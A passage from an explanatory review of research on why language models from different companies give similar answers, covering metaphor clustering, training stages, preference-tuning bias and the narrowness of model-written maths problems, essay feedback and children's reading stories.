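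The level of 0.7 may be too high. It is based only on answers written by models, and any shared style would make their different ideas look more alike, so different ideas from people might score lower. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated requests were hardly more similar when they came from one model (0.111) than when they came from two (0.109), so a model's own style adds almost nothing to the similarity when the topics differ. It may add something when the topic is the same, but measuring how much would require human answers.

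### One favourite metaphor

Labels show more directly whether models share ideas. The best-known figure in the original paper is a two-dimensional map of 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time, 50 from each of the 25 models. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and added 11 other topics, such as love, travel and food. A flat map shows only two of an embedding's many dimensions, which captured 25% to 41% of the variation in the answers. When the researchers used more dimensions, one clustering method gave 22 to 41 groups per topic, and two others gave 4 to 23. These counts depend heavily on each method's settings, so they mainly show that the answers form more than two groups.

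The labels are easier to interpret. Claude Fable 5 read nearly all of the 750 answers about time and labelled each one with what it compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some answers used several metaphors. Another 23 images each appeared in fewer than seven answers. In the original study's 2,150 answers from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

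The description of two clusters was wrong, but correcting it doesn't make the models look more varied, because two clusters of equal size would be more diverse than one image this dominant. Many of the rarer images also come from five models that sometimes replied with a list of metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, so two drawn at random would both use it about 72% of the time.

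Many models share this favourite. Each of the 43 models gave 50 answers, and about 1,939 of the 2,150 answers mention a river. A model that mentioned a river in fewer than half of its answers could add at most 24 to that total, so at least 35 of the 43 models must have mentioned one in at least half of their answers. By the same reasoning, so did at least 10 of the 15 models in the newer set.

However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics on most measures. Across all twelve, each topic's most common idea made up on average 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. That is still a large share, but a user who asked twice would have a good chance of getting a different idea.

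People may also favour the river as a metaphor for time. It is one of the oldest, and Schaeffer and colleagues trace it back to Heraclitus. If people also chose it in four answers out of five, the models would be reproducing a human preference accurately, but if people chose it in only one out of five, the models' answers would be much narrower than people's. We can't tell from Jiang and colleagues' data which is true, because they collected thousands of human ratings of the models' answers but no human answers to the requests. The critics have no usable human answers either.

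### Revisions to the paper

By October 2026, a version of the *Artificial Hivemind* paper was circulating with more cautious wording than the text the critics quote. In the earlier caption to the map of time metaphors, the answers "form just two primary clusters". The later caption refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", which describes the picture rather than the ideas. The main text of the later version still has "two primary visual clusters".

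The later version also qualifies the comparison with answers to unrelated requests, calling them "only a reference for the similarity scale, not a matched baseline". This concedes one of the critics' main points, that scoring far above unrelated answers does not measure how far models have converged.

The third change concerns the proposed solution. Jiang and colleagues had originally concluded that solutions "are needed at the model training level", because doubling the temperature and using a filter had limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about other methods, such as rewording the request. The later version describes methods that work without retraining as "an important part of the solution", and training as another part.

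The abstract still describes "strikingly similar outputs" from different models. Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply, and it is unclear whether the critique prompted the changes.

### Similarity among newer models

The models that Wenger and Kenett tested date from around 2024, but newer models don't seem to be more varied. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the Alternative Uses Test and the 100 everyday requests to 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They divided the models into nine successive periods and, within each period, compared only models from different companies. The average distance between the models' answers on alternative uses fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the everyday requests it fell much less, from about 0.34 to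 just above 0.32.

Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time with one randomly chosen model per company in each period, so that companies with many models would not dominate the result. The distance declined every time for both sets of requests. However, each model answered each request only once, and the researchers had not yet checked whether answer length affects the trend. If newer models list more uses for a hammer, two lists have more chances to overlap, and the distance could fall even if the ideas were as varied as before. The decline on everyday requests is also so small that users would probably not notice it.

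The choice of embedding model can make a large difference to these figures. A distance of 0.34 corresponds to a similarity of 0.66, which is lower than any of the averages Jiang and colleagues reported for different models on the same requests. The two teams tested different language models, but they also used different embedding models, so their numbers are not on the same scale.

Newer models also seem to repeat themselves about as much as older ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 between one model's answers to the same request across twelve topics, in line with the original study. The two studies used the same embedding model, which makes the comparison fairer, but they used different requests.

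### Other comparisons with human answers

There is now some evidence that models' answers are less varied than people's, at least for metaphors. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native speakers of English to write creative metaphors. They gave the same tasks to three models, prompting them with a description of each human participant, including age, education and first language, to encourage varied answers.

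Every set of model metaphors was still less varied than every set of human ones, including those by people who had received ideas from an AI. The most varied set in English, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 75.3% of the diversity of the metaphors that people wrote without help. Having the models write in the participants' native languages and then translate narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When Dong and Yakura raised the temperature, only GPT-4o mini at the highest setting exceeded the diversity at which the other models levelled off, and about one in seven of its words was then gibberish.

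This makes it less likely that models simply reproduce human preferences in metaphor. But each set came from a single model, so the experiment measures repetition within a model. It doesn't show how much variety a user would gain by combining all three.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, avoided the problems of embeddings by asking for numbers, which can be compared without judging whether two texts mean the same thing. They asked 26 models and about 250 people 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how many hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone and how many minutes a police traffic stop should take. The models' answers were broadly in line with people's but more uniform, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Uniformity is not always a fault in this setting, since a court may want consistent judgements.

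Stories can share a plot even when almost every sentence differs. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, found that stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3 often consist of plot elements that recur across many of the generated stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares stories by ten models with stories that people had posted for the same prompts on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. The human stories were consistently less similar to one another than the models' stories were, and stories by the same model were particularly similar.

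The forum may exaggerate the difference because people who post there can read earlier replies to a prompt and avoid repeating them, which a model given only the prompt cannot do.

Some models give more varied answers than people do on some measures. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares how evenly people and models spread their answers over the words they use. People had the most even spread in two sentence-completion tasks, but in a word-association task Gemini 2.5 had a more even spread than people under one set of high-temperature conditions. On a related measure of how far answers concentrate on a few common words, people were average in all three tasks. These measures count words rather than ideas, and other models, including ChatGPT 4.1 and Grok 4.1, were less varied than Gemini 2.5.

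The evidence is therefore strongest for the fairly narrow claim that many models, including models from different companies, give the same answers most often. How much less varied their answers are than people's depends on the task and the measure. In the alternative uses task, the gap halved when only single words were counted, and in word association one model's answers were as varied as people's. Models might also be no less varied than people on a request with an obvious human favourite, such as a metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues think the most valuable next study would collect human answers to the same requests.

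## Why separately built models converge

A narrowing of each model's outputs would explain why one model keeps giving the same answer, but not why models from different companies give the same one. Something must also push the models in the same direction. The likely causes are text that several developers collected, example answers from similar sources, raters with similar tastes, and text that other models wrote. Researchers have tested these mostly with metaphors, poems, book reviews and one-word answers, so we can only infer that the same causes operate when a model writes exercises.

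### Overlapping pretraining text

Developers gather much of their pretraining text from the same places. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) compared published descriptions of training data and found that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft had all used parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for some of their models. OpenAI, Meta and Google had also used Wikipedia and collections of books.

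Developers' descriptions of their training data become vague after 2023. Meta named the sources for its first Llama model, but for Llama 4 it mentioned only public data, licensed data and information from its own products. OpenAI gave no sources for GPT-4. Vu and colleagues suspect that copyright lawsuits are the reason. Outsiders therefore can't test directly whether leading models trained on more of the same text also give more similar answers.

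Models could have the same favourites even if they were trained on entirely different documents. Pretraining adjusts a model's probabilities to match those in its training text as closely as possible, so phrasing that is common in human writing is also common in the model's output. Suppose that 70% of the probability problems on the web involved balls in a bag. A model trained on a large sample of the web would use balls in about 70% of its probability problems, and so would a model trained on a different large sample.

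However, this would leave the models about as varied as the people who wrote the text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares the chance that two of a model's answers match with the chance that two answers from the original text match. It proves that the gap can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those in the text. Training reduces this divergence, so a model that had learned its text almost perfectly could not be much less varied than the text.

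Finished chat models produce much less varied writing than humans do. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) introduced the term "generative monoculture" for outputs that vary less than the human texts a model learned from. They collected ten human reviews from Goodreads for each of 742 books, had models write up to ten reviews of each book, and used a classifier to label every review positive (1) or negative (0).

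| Reviews written by | Books with an average score above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama-2 after pretraining only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, made from Llama-2 by supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, made from Llama-2 by preference tuning | 82.1% |

With the simpler of two prompts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 100%, so someone reading their reviews could not tell that a book had divided its readers. The pretrained model's reviews stayed close to the human ones, which suggests that most of the narrowing happens after pretraining. The comparison is rough because different developers made the two chat models with different data, and Wu and colleagues could only guess that the training text included Goodreads.

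Narrowing also had benefits in their second task, programming. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet solved problems correctly more than twice as often as people did and wrote programs that ran faster, but their correct solutions used a smaller range of algorithms.

Word frequency only partly explains which answers models favour. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 63% of the answers. If the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text, that share would have been 12%. The models' favourite was the most frequent word in only 14 categories. For example, "potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", but it was only 4 of the 828 vegetables named. More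 frequent words did still tend to be named more often.

In a 2026 paper whose main experiments are on supervised fine-tuning, Fortier, Chen and West report a similar preliminary finding for metaphors. They report that how often an answer appears in the pretraining text does not by itself predict whether models converge on it, although they did not analyse the pretraining collections directly.

These findings don't rule out pretraining as the source. Word counts include every use of a word, and "potato" may be frequent because it appears in recipes, while "carrot" may be what people write when they need an example of a vegetable. Nobody has counted how often each word is used as an example. Even a perfect count might not fully explain the models' answers, which were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human answers.

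### Supervised fine-tuning

The example answers in supervised fine-tuning could teach a model new favourites, or they could teach it only how to answer a request, bringing out favourites it already had. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues for the second possibility.

They began with two model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 3. The Allen Institute for AI has published a version of each from every stage of training. They had each version answer the 100 everyday requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, 50 times per request. The table gives the average embedding similarity between one model's answers to the same request. The final stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

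| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

OLMo 3's answers were already almost as similar after supervised fine-tuning as they were at the end of training. This was less true of Tulu 3. After supervised fine-tuning, the similarity of its answers was near 0.7, about the level Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, and preference tuning then added nearly 0.1. In both families, later training raised the overall similarity but hardly changed which requests had the most uniform answers.

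The table has no column for the base models, because they don't reliably answer requests. It therefore can't show whether supervised fine-tuning caused the similarity or revealed it. To find out, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples without metaphors and 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 used images that might influence the result or dealt with the five topics the researchers planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

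The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. For most topics it kept returning to one image, such as a river for time or a photograph for nostalgia. On average, the most common image appeared in 39% of the metaphors on a topic. The model could not have learned these images from the examples, because the examples didn't contain them.

Next, the researchers added a single metaphor for each topic and repeated the training. When the new metaphor used the most common image for its topic, that image's average share of answers rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12% of answers. Metaphors about food, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", had no such effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. When the researchers repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training data,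 the model adopted it after five to seven copies.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. The test with repeated copies shows that this conclusion is too strong. Seven copies are less than 1% of about a thousand examples, so a scenario that recurs in a developer's example answers could plausibly become a new favourite. Still, the model's resistance to a single example is striking, because it was trained on the sandwich example 14 times. Commercial developers use far larger sets, and the experiment doesn't show how many copies would be enough there.

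Base models also repeated the same metaphors under some prompts. The researchers tested Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 before any post-training. The models' completions of "Here is a metaphor about time" varied, with images including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chat assistant might, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but each had a different most common metaphor for nostalgia.

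This is some of the most direct evidence that separately pretrained models can tend towards the same outputs before post-training. It covers only five topics, and the models fully agreed on two of them. The base models may also have been trained on conversations with chat assistants, since recent web text contains them. The researchers suggest this may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

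Fine-tuning on the 30 metaphors also changed Llama's most common image on three of the five topics, compared with the base model given the assistant-style prompt. For language, the image changed from a bridge to a map. The wording of the prompt had a large effect too. The base model used a river for time in 82% of its answers after three well-known metaphors, but in only 27% after three less conventional ones. A base model therefore seems to have several images that could become its most common one, and the prompt or the training examples help determine which one does.

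The source of the example answers also matters. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 from the base model onwards. They measured the variety in meaning among 16 answers to each prompt, on 15 tasks including summaries, stories and mathematics. The Think version was trained on 2.3 million worked answers from just two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in preference tuning. The Instruct version was trained on a broader set that included answers from several OpenAI models, and lost 38% in the first stage and 23% in the second.

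The two versions kept similar shares of the original variety, 38% and 34%. The comparison between them is imperfect because the developers built Instruct on top of the fine-tuned Think model instead of starting from the base. Other versions, which skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, kept 93% on average. However, their stories were only about as good as the base model's, while a language model acting as judge preferred the stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

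Separately built models may also converge because some are trained on the answers of others. The Allen Institute used answers from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI models to train OLMo 3, which may therefore have picked up the scenarios those models habitually use. This is an inference, because Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety within OLMo 3's outputs, not how closely they resemble those of the other models.

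Parikh measured resemblance to other models in three openly published training sequences. Supervised fine-tuning moved the models furthest towards the one-word answers that the other models gave, and later stages changed little. This could be because the models were fine-tuned on shared example answers, or because fine-tuning brought out favourite answers from similar pretraining text.

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model more varied. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models from Google and Alibaba on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, in three of the four models, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. With enough human answers, this ratio came close to 1 for all four. In a programming task, some of the models started out more varied than people, and the same kind of training reduced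 their variety towards the human level.

Fortier and colleagues warn that more diverse example answers might not directly solve the problem. Because they changed only one metaphor at a time, their warning may not apply to training on large numbers of human answers, as Skobelev and colleagues did. A developer who wanted varied probability problems would probably need many human-written problems for each kind of request, rather than one unusual problem among thousands of ordinary ones.

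### Preference tuning

Preference tuning could make models more alike if raters working for different companies all tend to like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias and derive its effect on a model's answers.

They use the probability p(y) that a base model gives an answer y as a measure of how familiar the answer is. A rater's reward for the answer is then

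reward(y) = usefulness(y) + α ln p(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. If α is 0, raters care only about usefulness. If it is positive, they give the more familiar of two equally useful answers a higher reward.

Developers don't simply maximise the reward, because the model could then drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number β sets its strength. The best possible result under this penalty has a known form, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

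new probability(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(reward(y) ÷ β)

Inserting the biased reward produces the factor exp(α ln p(y) ÷ β), which equals p(y) raised to the power α/β. Together with the p(y) that was already there, this gives

new probability(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness(y) ÷ β)

The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so only the power matters. The power is above 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias.

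Suppose a model has three equally useful metaphors for time, with shares of 0.5 for a river, 0.3 for a thief and 0.2 for a weaver. If α equals β, the power is 2, so the shares are squared to give 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two answers use the same metaphor rises from 38% to 50%. Typicality bias has the same mathematical effect on whole answers as a temperature of 0.5 has on single tokens.

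Sharpening makes models more similar to each other only if they already have the same most likely output. The table shows the chance that two models choose the same metaphor. In the middle column, both models have the shares above. In the right-hand column, the second model's shares for river and thief are swapped.

| Power | Both favour the river | One favours the river, the other the thief |
|---|---|---|
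| 1 | 38% | 34% |
| 2 | 50% | 32% |
| 4 | 76% | 19% |

Typicality bias can therefore make separately built models converge only if something like shared pretraining text makes the same responses most likely in each. Otherwise, it would make each model more repetitive and the models less similar to one another.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias using HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether raters had scored the more familiar answer higher for overall helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from the Chinese model GLM 4.5, both clearly above zero. Base models from two companies gave similar results, as one would expect if they largely agree on which text is familiar.

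The estimate doesn't give the power for a real model, because the power depends on β, which developers set themselves, and because the researchers measured familiarity as an average per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in usefulness. Raters may sometimes prefer a familiar answer because it is easier to understand, which could help a pupil.

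*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) likewise attributes most of the narrowing to preference tuning. Liu had models answer each factual question ten times and counted the questions for which all ten answers had similar wording. In one Mistral-based training sequence, the share of such questions was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference tuning. The size of the effect depended heavily on how developers trained the model. The share was 0.5% for a Tulu 3 model, while for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B it rose from 1.0% in the base version to 28.5% in the finished version.

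These rates do not necessarily contradict Fortier and colleagues, who found Tulu 3's answers already quite similar before preference tuning. Liu counted only questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. Answers can become much more similar on average before that happens, so the main change can appear at different stages depending on the measure.

The typicality account is largely consistent with Fortier and colleagues' account of where favourite answers come from. The typicality formula raises the probability of answers that were already likely, and Fortier and colleagues found such answers in base models. Zhang and colleagues also recovered part of the base model's variety by asking for several answers with their probabilities, which suggests that post-training makes many of the alternatives less likely to appear but doesn't remove them.

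The two accounts differ on when most of the narrowing happens, but even in Zhang and colleagues' own measurements, much of it happens during supervised fine-tuning. When the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 wrote poems, a diversity score based on embeddings fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8% after preference tuning. Each stage removed about half of the remaining diversity. Typicality bias in ratings can't directly explain the first drop, because the model had not yet learned from any ratings.

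The bias could have contributed indirectly by entering one stage earlier, through the example answers. Developers may choose answers that people like, or take them from models that have already gone through preference tuning, as happened with the GPT-4 answers used for OLMo 3. None of these studies tested this possibility.

### Text written by other models

Models can also learn from one another without anyone intending it. People publish worksheets and other text from many chatbots online, and developers who later collect web pages to train new models may include that text. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote up to 40% of the content on some popular sites, such as Quora.

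They built a mathematical model of what might follow. Several developers each start with public text that they all share and private text of their own. In every later round, all their models add new text to a common pool, and each developer retrains on a mixture of the original text and the pool. The researchers worked out the consequences for linear regression, a much simpler method than a language model, because they could derive exact formulas for it.

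Training on a small or moderate share of generated text from the pool made the models more accurate, because that text could carry information from one developer's private text to the others. The gain was larger when the private texts differed more. But the models could also drift towards a consensus, and if developers stopped using human text altogether, errors built up from one round to the next.

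The same researchers then experimented with three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Meta. One copy started with questions about physics, chemistry and biology, another with school mathematics problems, and the third with school science questions. Over 15 rounds, the researchers trained each copy on a mixture of its own material, public books and text that all three had generated.

Without generated text, each copy was clearly worse at the others' subjects. One copy had an error score of about 3 on a task where the specialist scored about 2. When half of the training text came from the pool, that copy's score also fell to about 2. It benefited by learning something about a subject that its own material did not cover, but the copies also came to perform similarly.

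Two models can be equally good at mathematics and still write quite different problems. The researchers measured prediction errors, not variety. The three copies also started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment provides little evidence about models with different origins.

An earlier experiment measured variety directly, but only for a single line of models. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT-350M on human text, had it generate a replacement for the whole training set, and trained a fresh copy on the result. Over six rounds, the outputs became less varied in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, most strongly in creative tasks such as writing stories. The loss was probably larger than it would be in practice, because each new copy was trained only on its predecessor's text. Vu and colleagues point to later work in which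 keeping some of the original human text stopped errors from growing without limit.

If generated text on the web were the main cause of convergence, models should grow steadily more alike with each release. Parikh found this trend in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families. Anthropic's Claude models followed it until Claude Opus 4.5, which gave the most conventional answers of all 105 models, but the fifth generation was more distinctive again. Developers also change their example answers and rating methods between releases, so even the steady trends don't show how much of the convergence comes from the web.

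## What the sameness looks like in exercises, lesson plans and feedback

Researchers have studied the causes of convergence mostly in metaphors and one-word answers, but a few have now measured sameness in teaching material. Tan and colleagues published the most thorough measurements in November 2026, on mathematics problems and comments on essays. Research on lesson plans is less exact, and the best counts of recurring names and settings still come from ordinary stories.

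### Wording and meaning in problems and comments

The human-written problems came from Illustrative Mathematics, a free American curriculum. Tan and colleagues took practice problems from the ends of its lessons, dropped duplicates and any problem that depended on a picture or table, and kept the 20 units with the most remaining problems. This left 1,477 problems, about 74 per unit, from sixth grade to the later years of high school. The human comments came from 61 American English teachers with an average of eight years' experience. They wrote 3,021 comments on particular passages in 448 pupils' essays, which answered 18 assignments.

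Six models then did the same work. Two were commercial, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and four were versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that anyone can download. For mathematics, each model received the curriculum's description of a unit and a request for one practice problem. For feedback, it received an assignment and a pupil's essay, and had to comment on passages it chose.

The table shows how alike the texts within each unit or assignment were before masking. Word overlap is Self-BLEU, similarity is their average embedding similarity, and higher numbers mean less variety.

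| Writer | Problems: word overlap | Problems: similarity | Comments: word overlap | Comments: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.394 | 0.347 | 0.270 | 0.246 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.852 | 0.651 | 0.460 | 0.369 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.803 | 0.536 | 0.482 | 0.312 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.882 | 0.664 | 0.535 | 0.343 |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion | 0.683 | 0.491 | 0.391 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.771 | 0.528 | 0.504 | 0.368 |
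| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.931 | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.312 |

Every model scores higher than people in every column. The gap is widest in mathematics, where GPT-5.2's word overlap is more than twice the human figure. More capable models are not reliably more varied. The small Llama 3.1 wrote more varied problems than GPT-5.2, although more of Llama's were unusable.

In mathematics, the greater variety of human writing comes partly from names and numbers. With those masked, the models' word overlap was 25% to 56% above the human level, down from 73% to 136%. The gap shrank partly because masking pushes every score towards the maximum of 1. For essay comments, masking widened the gap in similarity from 27–50% to 48–59%. Much of the apparent variety in the models' comments had come from the words they quoted from pupils or suggested to them.

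The request may explain part of the difference in mathematics. The curriculum's problems were written for individual lessons, while the models were given only a description of the whole unit, the same one each time. The models also had to keep each problem to one main activity, whereas some of the curriculum's problems have several parts. A teacher who described each day's lesson would probably get a wider range of problems over a unit than the models produced here.

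Some evidence for this comes from a different setting. *Unraveling Creativity Through Variability* (Braccini, Aguzzi and Baldini, 2026) compared answers from models and people who were asked to respond as five-year-olds would. The models' answers varied less than the people's, and the gap was larger when the same question was repeated than across different questions. The mathematics figures therefore apply best to many teachers making the same general request, each in a new chat.

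### What the tasks require of pupils

The differences between models and people are easier to interpret when problems are sorted by instructional form, meaning what pupils have to do. About 49% of the human-written problems required pupils to compute an answer, compared with 81% of the models'. Roughly another 15% of the models' problems required pupils to construct something routine, such as a graph or an equation. The other seven types in Tan and colleagues' scheme made up the remaining 4%, with analysing someone's reasoning and connecting two representations each below 1%.

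In a set of 30 problems with this mix, about 24 would require computing, and only one would require anything other than computing or constructing. Even if 1% of problems required pupils to analyse an error, a teacher who requested 20 would have an 82% chance of getting none. The effective number of task types is a little under two, out of a possible nine.

Tan and colleagues compared the wording of each model's problems only with other problems by the same model. Their similarity scores therefore measure repetition within a model and can't show whether GPT-5.2 and Gemini wrote the same problems. The task types give a little more evidence about similarity across models. Computing and constructing make up 96% of all the problems, so if the six models contributed equally to the total, at least 76% of every model's problems must be of these types. The models thus share a narrow range of task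 types, though they may use different scenarios.

Computing is a broad category that includes both finding a sale price and solving an equation, so a narrower classification can reveal repetition inside it. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) examines mathematics questions that a model wrote for its own training. A language model sorted 200 of them by their underlying mathematical structure, and the three largest groups contained 59.5% of the questions. To discourage repetition, the training system had grouped questions with similar wording, but this method split the largest structural group into 22 clusters. These questions were never meant for pupils, but a teacher who skims teaching material for repeated wording could miss the same kind of repetition.

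In comments on essays, the models again favoured what teachers already did most:

| Type of comment | Teachers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Asks for more content or detail | 18% | 28% |
| Supplies the correction | 25% | 56% |
| Tells the pupil to do something | 47% | 73% |

The first two rows describe the revision requested in a comment, and the last two describe the comment's phrasing. One comment can count in several rows. The models' feedback less often included requests for pupils to explain what an idea implied, judge whether a passage worked, or connect ideas from different parts of the essay. It also contained fewer questions and seldom included a reader's reaction to the writing.

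In a sample of nine comments by Gemini 3.5 Flash on one pupil's essay about censorship, five corrected the spelling of "separate", and the other four also corrected spelling, apostrophes or a confused word. The test required the model to offer many possible responses, so a pupil would be unlikely to receive all nine. Of nine comments by teachers on the same essay, only one was a general reminder about grammar. Another pointed out that a sentence undercut the pupil's own argument, and a third asked what the pupil's ideas would make possible. Tan and colleagues chose their examples at random, but from assignments with especially large gaps, so the typical contrast is smaller.

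### How far the human comparison can be trusted

Tan and colleagues conclude that models amplify the most common routines of human teaching. Their numbers are consistent with this, but whether models amplify these routines or only reproduce them depends on which human material serves as the reference. If 81% of the practice problems people have put online require a computation, the models would be reproducing the usual mix quite accurately, and Illustrative Mathematics would be the exception. The study can't rule this out because it uses only one curriculum as its reference for mathematics.

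This matters less in practice. A school that replaced Illustrative Mathematics with problems from these models would lose variety either way, though one that replaced a book of drills might lose little or none.

The human material is also narrow. Almost half of the curriculum's problems require a computation, and almost half of the teachers' comments request a mechanical fix. Leaving out problems that need a picture or table may have made the curriculum look narrower than it is, since tasks such as matching a graph to an equation often need one. The quality check had a similar effect, because about 15% of the curriculum's problems failed the test of relevance to their unit, and the researchers found that the ones they reviewed were revision of earlier material. Revision adds variety to a pupil's work, but a model that is given only the current unit is unlikely to include it.

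The human comments used for comparison came from a pool of 61 people. A single teacher's comments might be much more repetitive than the pool's, so the comparison doesn't show whether a pupil would get more varied feedback from a model or from their own teacher.

A language model also assigned the labels behind these counts, and its errors matter most for the rarest types. A second model agreed with the first on 90% of mathematics labels, 76% of revision-type labels and 68% of phrasing labels. The researchers traced many disagreements to errors by the second model and corrected the first model's instructions before the final count.

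### Recurring characters, objects and settings

Counting instructional forms doesn't show how often the same scenario recurs. An earlier version of the research, *Can Large Language Models Match Human Diversity in Educational Content Generation?*, also measured the contexts of mathematics problems. The November version uses task types instead, and mentions only briefly that the human-written problems draw on a wider range of contexts and objects.

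Its sample problems for a statistics unit illustrate this. The five from the curriculum are about a question asked of sixth-graders, the pandas at a zoo, two girls' bowling scores, an invented set of numbers and the weight of elephant seals. Of the five from Qwen 2.5, two are about the books pupils read over the summer, two are about visitors to a local park and one is about customers' pets. The model had received extra training on human-written problems, but its problems still repeated the same few survey topics. Five problems from one small model can't show how common this repetition is.

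People repeat scenarios too. *Textbook, Teacher, and AI-Generated Word Problems and Third Graders' Evaluations of Them* reports that problems from all three sources included contexts about collections. By contrast, *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2025) treats sameness in Python exercises as a particular weakness of models and tests a remedy.

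Recurring characters are well documented in stories for children learning to read. Shen, Gilda and colleagues (2026), in *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs*, used a kindergarten to second-grade reading curriculum with 129 lessons, each of which practises particular sounds. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had each written ten stories per lesson, and the researchers trained three smaller models on these 2,580 stories.

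The small models' stories repeatedly featured Sam, Pam, mats, pigs and a farm, sometimes all together. The same elements already recurred in the stories by Llama 3.3. GPT-4o's stories were less repetitive, but they reused place names, putting them in different states such as Ohio, Illinois and Kansas. The small models had apparently learned these patterns from the models that wrote their training stories, which is one of the few direct signs in teaching material that recurring scenarios can pass from one model to another.

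The names Sam and Pam may also have less worrying explanations. Shen and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 only a small list of keywords. Beginners' stories must also use short words with the right sounds, so human authors have few names to choose from as well. The researchers had no human-written stories for the same lessons, so they could not tell how much of the sameness came from the models and how much from the limits of the task.

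Their Self-BLEU scores are also inconclusive. For one of the small models, the score was 0.12 among stories for the same lesson and 0.40 among all its stories. Stories for different lessons are unlikely to be more alike than stories for the same one. The second score is probably higher because each story has well over a thousand others to match in the whole collection, but only about nine within its lesson.

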